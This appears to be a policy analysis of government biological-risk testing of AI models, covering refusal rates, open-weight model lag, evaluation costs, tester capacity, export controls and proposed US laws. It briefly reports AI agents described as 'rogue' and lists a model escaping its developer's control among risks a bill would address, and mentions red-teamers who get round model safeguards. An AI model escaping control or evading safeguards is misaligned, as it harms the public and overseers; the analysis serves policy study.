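Closed models' refusals also change after release. Over three months, while SecureBio was finishing its study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% because Google had added a filter, and those of GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 fell. Testers must therefore test closed models repeatedly to know how safe they are, which is a fair reason to spend more time on the leading labs. A downloaded model changes only if its user alters it, so a test of its refusals stays valid for longer.

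### How much warning a test of the leader gives

How much early warning a test of a frontier model gives depends on how far other models lag behind it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index. That is a gap of eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. CAISI's and UK AISI's estimates of the lag in general and cyber capability range from about four to ten months.

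The average hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, about the same as its figure for cyber. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap. It found almost twice the lag on private tests, although some of the difference may be because outside companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly.

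Suppose a closed model with a dangerous capability comes out in month 0, and the first open-weight model to match it comes out in month L. If testers report on the closed model in month t, everyone else has L − t months to prepare. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, might take P months to arrange. It will be ready in time only if

L − t ≥ P.

The table uses invented values of one month for t and four months for P.

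| Lag (L) | Warning (L − t) | When preparations finish |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 months | 2 months before the open-weight model |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month after it |
| 2 months | 1 month | 3 months after it |

Testing before release helps, because t can then be negative. If testers reported a month before the closed model came out, a four-month lag would give five months' warning, and the preparations would finish a month early. Only people who hear the result can use that time, so a secret finding may warn officials but would not help a DNA supplier unless someone passed it on.

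Nobody knows the lag, L, in month 0. The LessWrong analysis measures it as the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, for example, were 4.3 months apart. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this can be measured only after the open model has caught up. Until then, testers have to assume that past lags will continue. The lags in the biology results above range from four months on one test to more than six on another, so a cautious official would plan for the shortest plausible lag.

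Before month L, no open-weight model has the capability, so a test of the leader is the best evidence available. From month L onwards, a test of the leader can't replace testing the open-weight models themselves, because it doesn't show which of them have caught up or how readily they answer dangerous requests. Models with similar knowledge can behave very differently. On the pathogen test, Beam and GLM-5.2 scored 0.3 points apart, but Beam refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests and GLM-5.2 refused at most 35.9%.

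For expert-level knowledge of laboratory work, that point has passed. Open-weight models were already close to the leading models on OpenAI's troubleshooting test in August 2025, and by January 2026 Kimi K2.5 could beat the average expert on all three ABC-Bench tasks. The need for early warning therefore can't explain why governments have published no such tests of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It is still a good reason to test the leading models first for more advanced abilities, such as help with novel weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have set thresholds for these abilities and say their own models have not crossed them.

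But testing every follower would add little. An attacker needs only one capable model, so the first open-weight model to cross a threshold matters far more than the fifth. Reflection judges its own releases in a similar way, and it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because comparable open-weight models were already available. That may be right for Beam, but if every developer does the same, only the first to cross the threshold has any reason to hold back. A developer may not know that it is first unless someone has tested its model and its competitors' models in the same way.

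### Biological design tools

Early warning from frontier labs works worst for biological design tools, because the developers, many of them university groups, are often not following those labs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. The analysis looked closely at 57 of the most advanced tools. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it.

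Size and training cost are poor guides to how dangerous these tools are, because so much depends on the biological data they learn from. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion units of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability. The model was no larger than before, so a rule based on computing power or company spending would have treated both versions alike, even though the second could do something the developers had tried to prevent.

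The known dangers are still limited. The 16 working viruses that scientists made with Evo models infect bacteria, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen and experiments confirmed it. Guerra told Axios in August that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology had not been crossed. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she says that open-source tools and data worry her more than those of drug companies, which already restrict access.

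General-purpose models could make the specialised tools easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could manage the first steps of operating such tools, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Testing frontier models for this skill would give some warning about who could use a design tool, but would not show what the tool can design.

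If governments are neglecting these tools, that is evidence against the claim that testing follows the risk. It hardly supports the claim that testing protects established labs, because a university's protein model doesn't compete with OpenAI for customers. A simpler explanation for any neglect is that these tools need a different kind of test.

### Whether the scores measure danger

All of these tests take place on a computer, but an attacker would also have to succeed in a laboratory. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls it "an open question" how benchmark scores relate to real-world risk. Developers still rely heavily on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

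The most direct evidence on laboratory work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. It gave some of its 153 novices access to AI models from mid-2025 and compared them with novices without access. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that represent parts of producing a virus. The main result was that the models did not significantly improve the novices' ability to complete the work, though Chan and colleagues note modest gains on some intermediate steps.

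The models may have helped despite the null result. Marshall and colleagues point out that many people in both groups failed to complete the full sequence, which made any difference harder to detect. To use invented numbers, if 5% of novices finished without a model and 10% finished with one, two groups of about 76 people each would have roughly four and eight finishers. The trial would then have had at best about a one-in-five chance of finding that doubling statistically significant.

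The results are different for work done entirely on a computer. In another 2026 study, which Chan and colleagues also describe, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Models may therefore help beginners with planning and analysis long before they help them much with lab work. Some researchers dispute this and argue that the practical barriers are lower than most people assume.

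Reflection's own trial shows how difficult this is to measure. It asked 20 people without a scientific education to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus in five hours, half of them with Beam and half with Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, which averaged 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero and one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. However, the trial had no group without a model, so it could not measure uplift. The average or typical score may also be the wrong measure, since a single success could be enough to cause a disaster.

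The null result of the larger trial weakens one premise of the risk explanation. If the leading models of mid-2025 gave beginners little help in the laboratory, then neither high scores on question sets nor the precautionary safeguards that developers introduced that year proved that the models were dangerous. But testers can follow a risk that is still uncertain, and they would have good reason to re-examine the most capable models, which are the most likely to change the result. The trial also makes it easier to excuse the lack of tests on open-weight models, at least for models no better than those the beginners used.

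The trial gives limited support to the entrenchment explanation. Critics such as LeCun say that leading labs exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules, and they can cite the null result. But the result does not show that anyone exaggerated on purpose, and it is not evidence about how testers choose developers. If the danger is small, leaving an open-weight model untested does less harm to public safety, but it could still deprive the model's developer of whatever commercial benefit a test brings.

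Neither side can rely on the trial for long, because open-weight models have overtaken the models of mid-2025. On Epoch's index, o3 scores 147.3 and Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147.4. Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026. Researchers could repeat the trial with a newer open-weight model, but they would need a laboratory and considerably more than 153 volunteers.

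## Whether testers are too few to explain the pattern

If government testing follows risk, the main way to explain the gaps in the public record is a shortage of testers. A shortage explains missing laboratory studies, which take months, better than it explains missing question-set tests, which take hours to run.

### Budgets, staff and the number of models

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base budget of $11 million a year for CAISI and a request for another $16 million. It does not give CAISI's headcount, but NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, including CAISI's. On its website, the British AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to government supercomputers.

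UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). That is about a dozen a year since it opened. CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but several may have been of the same model.

There appears to be no official count of notable model releases to compare with these figures. The RAND review of open-weight models covered 37 families released in 16 months, or about 28 a year, and it excluded all closed models. At its average pace, UK AISI could not have tested even one model from each of these families, so testers have to choose which models to test.

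CAISI plans to publish even less than it tests. NIST expects it to publish four reports on frontier models in fiscal year 2027 with its present budget, or eight with the increase. CAISI published five such reports in the year to September 2026, all on Chinese models.

### What a biological test costs

Neither government appears to have published the cost of a biological test. The figures in this table are rough calculations from invented assumptions.

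| | Question set | Expert red-teaming | Laboratory study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per model | Hours or days | Two weeks | Most of a year |
| People | One engineer, once specialists have written the questions | Six specialists | About 860 volunteers, plus supervisors |
| Cost per model | $600 | $54,000 | $860,000, before laboratory costs |
| Cost for 40 models | $24,000 | $2.1 million | $34 million |

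The question set has 600 questions, as many as the chemistry set that Scale AI developed with CAISI. If each answer costs 10 cents, asking every question ten times costs $600. Writing the questions takes specialists much longer than running the test, but they do it only once, and private testers such as SecureBio already have biology questions with known answers. Large open-weight models also need expensive hardware, but testers who have already set up a model for other tests can run another question set on it for little extra money.

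Low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The warning was about cyber tests, where a model may do better with more computing power. If the same is true in biology, a low score on a low-budget test gives little reassurance, though a high score is still a reason to look further.

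Red-teaming takes far more skilled labour. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes teams of biosecurity experts and specialists in getting round a model's defences. The table assumes each expert earns $169,279 a year, the higher of the two salaries NIST budgets for new CAISI scientists, plus 37% for benefits.

CAISI could afford to red-team 40 models, but it would struggle to find the people. The work would take 480 specialist-weeks, or about ten experts working full-time for a year. NIST's budget request would add 34 posts, including five evaluation scientists and two specialists in cyber attacks, but none has biology or chemistry in its title. CAISI would probably still have to borrow experts in those fields from other agencies or hire contractors.

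The laboratory study is the hardest to fit into any budget. Suppose again that 5% of novices complete the work without a model and 10% with one. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is 5% and p₂ is 10%. This gives about 430 people per group. If each spends 40 hours in the laboratory and receives $25 an hour, the payments alone come to about $860,000. With 20 places in the laboratory, the study would take 43 weeks.

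The shortage of testers is therefore a good explanation for the small number of red-teaming exercises and laboratory studies. It explains very little about question sets, since running one on all 40 models would cost about 0.2% of CAISI's current budget.

### Who may do the work

Security clearances further limit the number of testers, mainly for nuclear questions and for the secret assessments of who might attempt a biological attack. The government could get more help from people with clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and suitable technical staff, check the government's classified cyber assessments. The proposal does not cover biology, which would need different experts.

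Export controls can exclude foreign experts even when they work in the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American who shows controlled information to a Canadian colleague in Manhattan has exported it to Canada. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that two sets of rules can apply to biological tests:

- **The Export Administration Regulations**, which the Commerce Department runs, cover information with both civilian and military uses, such as unpublished methods for producing certain pathogens. Citizens of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperates against chemical and biological weapons, often need no licence.
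- **The International Traffic in Arms Regulations**, which the State Department runs, cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. Britain, Canada and Australia have some exemptions from these rules, but not for information about such agents.

A first licence under either set of rules can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. Companies can delay the release, use only American experts or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation covering tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is also somewhat unclear whether Americans could break a separate ban on assisting biological weapons development merely by testing a model. Bloomfield and colleagues think testing should not break the ban, but want the Commerce Department to confirm this.

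These limits give testers a reason to keep working with developers they know. Both departments can grant authorisations that last several years and name the foreign experts who may see the information. A developer that already has one can start its next test at once, whereas a newcomer may have to apply first.

The controls are a much smaller obstacle to testing with a question set. An American team can run the questions on a downloaded model and mark the answers automatically, without showing them to a foreign expert. Both sets of rules also exempt information that is already public, though a model's answer that combines public facts may still be controlled.

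### Overloaded testers

In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that developers now gave them days instead of weeks to study a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often had to share one connection with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Larger tests also needed more computing power, which had become more expensive.

Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Information about one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

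Most of the people quoted were from private organisations, so their complaints are indirect evidence about CAISI and UK AISI. Much of the pressure also came from developers' conditions rather than a lack of staff. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios that testers depend on developers for voluntary access and therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence.

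Testers of open-weight models avoid most of those difficulties, though they still have to pay for computing power. If anything, the complaints are a reason to spend some time on these models, because the same staff could test them without waiting for access.

### The dispute over whether American or British testers go first

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* says Politico had two sources, one of them a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business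 Standard republished as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving UK AISI access, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Mint suggests that Anthropic was following the White House's request, but none of these articles gives the date of that request.

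The American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Yet according to de Zoete's letter, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both statements can be true if American agencies tested Astra first and still left UK AISI enough time to test it before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long the access would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK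 To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The episode weakens the claim that a shortage of testers determines who tests what. A government worried mainly about that shortage would have welcomed help from the best-funded public testing body in the world. The US government instead asked it to wait, apparently so that American systems could be secured before foreign partners saw the models. For at least a few weeks, the government therefore had fewer testers than it could have had.

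But it is poor evidence for the entrenchment explanation. The request restricted what OpenAI and Anthropic could do and gave them no obvious advantage over smaller competitors. UK AISI was also free to spend the time on open-weight models.

### Why nobody has published the cheap test

The strongest evidence against the scarcity explanation is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI was already running the model on its own servers for other tests, so adding a set of biology questions with known answers would probably have taken only hours. UK AISI, whose budget is several times larger, has not published results from such a test for a named open-weight model either, so more money does not seem to be enough to get this testing done and published.

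Policy may explain some of the gap. GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* summarises a report, based on anonymous sources, that White House officials told leading AI companies the government planned to review only closed models for security risks. If so, the plan excluded open-weight models altogether instead of delaying their review. But it applied to the White House's own framework, not CAISI's weapons tests, and officials later reportedly prepared to include powerful open-weight models.

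Defenders of the testers can argue that the tests were run but not published. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that CAISI would keep evaluating models internally after the administration restricted its public reports in June 2026. Catenaa's *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* also describes a move from public disclosure to internal channels. However, the June restriction can't explain why CAISI's earlier reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro contained no biological capability results, although CAISI may already have been keeping such results secret.

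Publication could also be dangerous, because a government ranking of open-weight models by biological skill would help an attacker choose which one to download. The extra danger from a single overall score is probably small, since SecureBio and Reflection already publish scores for named open-weight models. The danger would be greater if the score came from a test based on secret knowledge of what has stopped earlier attackers. In that case, CAISI could still announce that it had tested a model without publishing the score.

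The best models already outscore human experts on simple question sets, so a tester might also think the sets are no longer worth running. This is a fair reason to prefer harder tests, but CAISI still publishes scores on GPQA Diamond, which has the same problem.

### From two partner labs to five

CAISI's announced partners grew from two to five in May 2026, which allows a rough test of what happens when testers can do more. If a shortage of testers had been the main obstacle, CAISI should have added capable developers it had not covered before as its capacity grew. The three additions, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, fit that prediction.

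They also fit the entrenchment explanation, because all three are large companies or have wealthy backers. An agreement gives CAISI access to a developer's models but does not show how many of them CAISI tests. The change may also have had nothing to do with capacity. CAISI was revising its older agreements at the time to match the administration's new priorities, and the three companies may have become willing to take part.

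The timing is a further problem, because the agreements came before most of the new money. NIST requested its large increase for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put the proposed total for CAISI at $28 million and showed that Congress was still working on the budget in June.

If Congress approves that increase, it would provide a better test. It would more than double CAISI's budget, and the request lists chemical and biological threats and Chinese frontier models among the subjects CAISI would study. If CAISI then tested leading open-weight models for biological capabilities, or accepted a small developer with a capable model, a shortage of testers would look like the better explanation for the earlier gaps. That explanation would be much harder to believe if CAISI spent the money on more tests of the same five companies and still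 didn't examine those models. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if CAISI published which models it had tested.

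## Whether being tested, or left out, affects competition

CAISI's agreements impose no duties on anyone who hasn't signed them. Testing could harm untested developers only if other rules build on it, or if buyers treat a government test as a mark of quality.

### The federal schemes and what outsiders lose

On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an order on early access to frontier models, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach that level. Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they offer it to other "trusted partners". The order does not mention biology, chemistry or CAISI.

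A small developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as covered, but it cannot work this out itself because the threshold is secret. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the NSA both sets and applies the standard, with no outside check, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

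The framework that the White House completed in August is narrower than the order. According to people briefed on the framework and cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either criterion. It therefore excludes open-weight models, and the same people expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

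The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, mentions biological and chemical threats. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the signatories promise internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. None of these is a government test.

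| Scheme | Who takes part | Weapons subjects | What an outsider goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Five developers announced so far | Biology and chemistry, among others | Expert findings about its own models |
| June order and August framework | Developers of closed models that the NSA judges advanced enough | None | Early contact with officials, and possible help in reaching public-sector users |
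| September accord | Six signatories | Biological and chemical threats | A seat at the signatories' meetings on standards |

All three schemes are voluntary, and none has a known penalty for staying out. But the accord's signatories have agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards", so other developers may eventually have to meet standards that their competitors wrote. Crowell & Moring warn that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and note that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The accord looks more like the cartel Andreessen feared than anything CAISI does, though its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which have no announced testing agreement.

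A legal briefing on Mondaq argues that taking part in the June scheme may become almost compulsory, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. These risks matter much more to a frontier lab that refuses than to a small developer that officials never expected to take part.

### Size thresholds in state and European law

State and European laws do impose duties, and thresholds determine which developers have them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds.

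The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold, 10^25 operations, and no revenue test. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, so the developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. These audits probably cost a developer more than publishing documents does.

A computing threshold can apply to a start-up that raises money for one large training run. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the European threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million, while reaching the American one would cost about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could afford to reach the European threshold and perhaps the American one.

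A revenue threshold protects that start-up, but it also protects some developers of very capable models. CAISI put Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. On that figure, the company behind GLM-5.2 would escape the heavier duties in California and New York, while a lab with OpenAI's revenue would bear them. One would expect laws meant to protect the leaders to do the opposite. The result is also a problem for anyone who wants the rules to follow danger, because Z.ai's model performs at about the level OpenAI's flagship reached six months earlier.

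Buyers would learn little from California's revenue threshold, because revenue is a poor signal of a model's quality and they can already judge a developer's size. The NSA's designation, by contrast, implies that the government considers a model among the most capable, which its developer could use as a selling point. A developer whose model missed the level would learn only that it had failed to meet a secret standard.

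None of these four laws requires a developer to pass a government test before releasing a model. They can raise a small developer's costs, especially in Europe, but they don't give the leading labs official approval or deny it to anyone else.

### What a test would cost a large and a small developer

The table roughly compares developers' budgets with Wilson's 2024 estimate of $235,000 for a high-quality set of tests. The large developer's budget is $1 billion a year, the amount of research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested as a threshold for special rules. The other two budgets are invented.

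| | Large developer | Small developer | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual training budget | $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million |
| One set of tests | 0.02% | 2.4% | 24% |
| Four sets of tests a year | 0.09% | 9.4% | 94% |
| One month's delay | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The fee takes 2.4% of the small developer's budget, a hundred times the large developer's share, but that would rarely decide whether a company can compete. Repeated tests are a bigger problem. If every substantial update required a new test, a small developer with four updates a year would spend nearly a tenth of its budget on testing, and the university group could hardly continue.

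If a month's delay wastes a month's spending, as assumed in the bottom row, delay costs every developer the same share of its spending, so it doesn't favour large firms the way a fixed fee does. In practice, a large lab can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product may have no other income.

Delay can also hurt the leaders more. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, so a 30-day wait would use up about a quarter of that lead. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of Trump's order asked for 90 days, which would have used up about three-quarters.

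Small developers would bear these costs only if testing became compulsory.

### Whether buyers favour tested models

The clearest sign of a commercial advantage is in the June order, which directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure obtain cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models". Its examples of these operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The government may therefore help a model reach users if the NSA designates it, but an open-weight model could not qualify under the August framework.

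The advantage may be small, because CISA can also help these organisations obtain other cybersecurity tools, including open-weight ones, and officials later reportedly prepared to bring powerful open models into the framework. The advantage also depends entirely on cyber capability, as the order offers no similar help to a model that has been through a biological test.

A purchasing rule would affect competition much more. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House's cyber office was working on a framework that would require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments deployed them. A developer that could not get a test would then lose the whole public-sector market. The order Trump signed four weeks later contains no such requirement. CAISI's memorandum with the federal purchasing agency does not make a test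 a condition of sale either, at least in NIST's short description.

Private customers are harder to observe. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will turn to closed models that look "government-approved". She gives no example of a customer doing so. She also reports the opposite view, that companies outside the framework will find it easier to catch up because they face fewer obstacles.

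Some customers have moved towards open models for reasons that have little to do with testing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that business leaders have complained about the price of closed models. The chief executives of Microsoft and the defence contractor Palantir argue that customers can control their costs by running open models in their own data centres. Hugging Face said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against OpenAI's rogue agents, because the safeguards on the leading labs' closed models restrict cybersecurity work.

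The leading labs get some publicity when their model documentation lists vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but this is an unusual way to promote a product, and few customers read such documents. A case of CAISI turning away a capable developer would be better evidence of a barrier to competition, but neither NIST nor the companies have published anything about refusals.

### Anthropic's conflict with the administration

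Anthropic kept its testing agreement throughout its conflict with the administration. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the Pentagon banned the company in February, not March, and that the June restrictions forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic had renegotiated its agreement with CAISI by 5 May, after the ban. But the agreement didn't protect Anthropic from the June suspension, which came from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. CAISI and the Pentagon are separate bodies, so officials at one could have favoured Anthropic while those at the other punished it, but that doesn't explain the suspension.

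The conflict is weaker evidence about established labs as a group, because OpenAI and Google, which also have agreements, were among the companies best placed to win Anthropic's customers during those three weeks.

Several prominent technology executives reportedly objected to the order on early access before Trump postponed its signing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Their objections do not necessarily contradict the claim that leading companies want testing as a barrier, because a scheme that covers only the most advanced models would have delayed the leaders and hardly anyone else. A company that hoped to burden its smaller competitors would have had as much reason to oppose it as one that simply disliked delay.

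During the review, companies that join the August framework would also have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit their own employees' access, Axios reports. Labs use unreleased models for their own work, so a month of restricted access could slow their research as well as their sales. Officials who wanted to give the leading labs an advantage would probably have designed an easier review.

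### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Several proposals would let the government or another body stop a release. They differ in who does the testing and which developers bear the cost.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Which developers it targets | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies | Those with frontier models, open or closed, from any country | Models would eventually have to pass before US deployment |
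| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independent auditors | The largest, with duties that vary by size | The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Those with the most powerful models | A federal judge could suspend a model |
| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | The NSA | Those with "covered" models, under rules the Commerce Department would write | Release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations |

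Hassabis proposed his standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* while he was chief executive of Google DeepMind. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and its tests would cover biological threats. Labs would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*.

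Start-ups and universities would be exempt unless their models met the body's benchmarks for a frontier model. That would spare most small developers, but a challenger would take on the burden just as it caught up with the leaders, and would have to satisfy a body that its competitors largely fund. The independent board members might prevent abuse, depending on how many there are and who appoints them.

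The plan could be hardest on open-weight developers. According to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*, it would apply to frontier models "regardless of their country of origin or open-source status". If passing depends partly on how well safeguards resist attack, as ITPro's account suggests, an open-weight model would be at a disadvantage because its users can remove them. The danger might justify excluding such a model, but doing so would also remove a competitor that gives its models away.

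Amodei wants a federal agency with the power to block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic has since pitched lawmakers a more limited bill. CNA reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

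The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. Such a law would have made the June action against Anthropic much harder. The company may therefore want protection from the government, whether or not it also wants protection from competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

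The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say openly that they want to regulate only a few companies. Representative Scott Franklin, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". A sincere supporter of safety rules would also accept an exemption for small firms, so the bill's terms count somewhat against the strong version of the entrenchment explanation.

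The American AI Security Act comes closest to compulsory weapons testing by the government. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications. The agency would check whether the models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons or pose serious cyber threats. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead, so a shortage of testers couldn't keep a newcomer off the market indefinitely. The effect on small firms would depend largely on whether a company that modifies a downloaded model must submit it again, because many of them build their products that way.

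Representative Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight and that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances for the job. Under a voluntary system, as Adler observed, a company that delays a release for careful testing may lose ground to a less cautious rival. Supporters can therefore also argue that if every frontier developer has to wait, a company no longer loses ground by being careful. This works only among the companies that the law covers, and an American law would have little power over a Chinese model that people can download from abroad.

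Congress could give CAISI a basis in law without making its tests compulsory. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's principles for AI legislation also include a federal role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports. A law could require CAISI to publish its criteria and accept any developer that meets them. That would address the complaint about exclusion, but Congress would also have to pay for the extra work.

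None of these proposals is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and are eager to use them. But Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain.

### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. About two dozen organisations signed at first, and more than 270 had signed by the time Microsoft closed the list. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say relying on a few closed models would weaken competition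 and leave society exposed if one failed.

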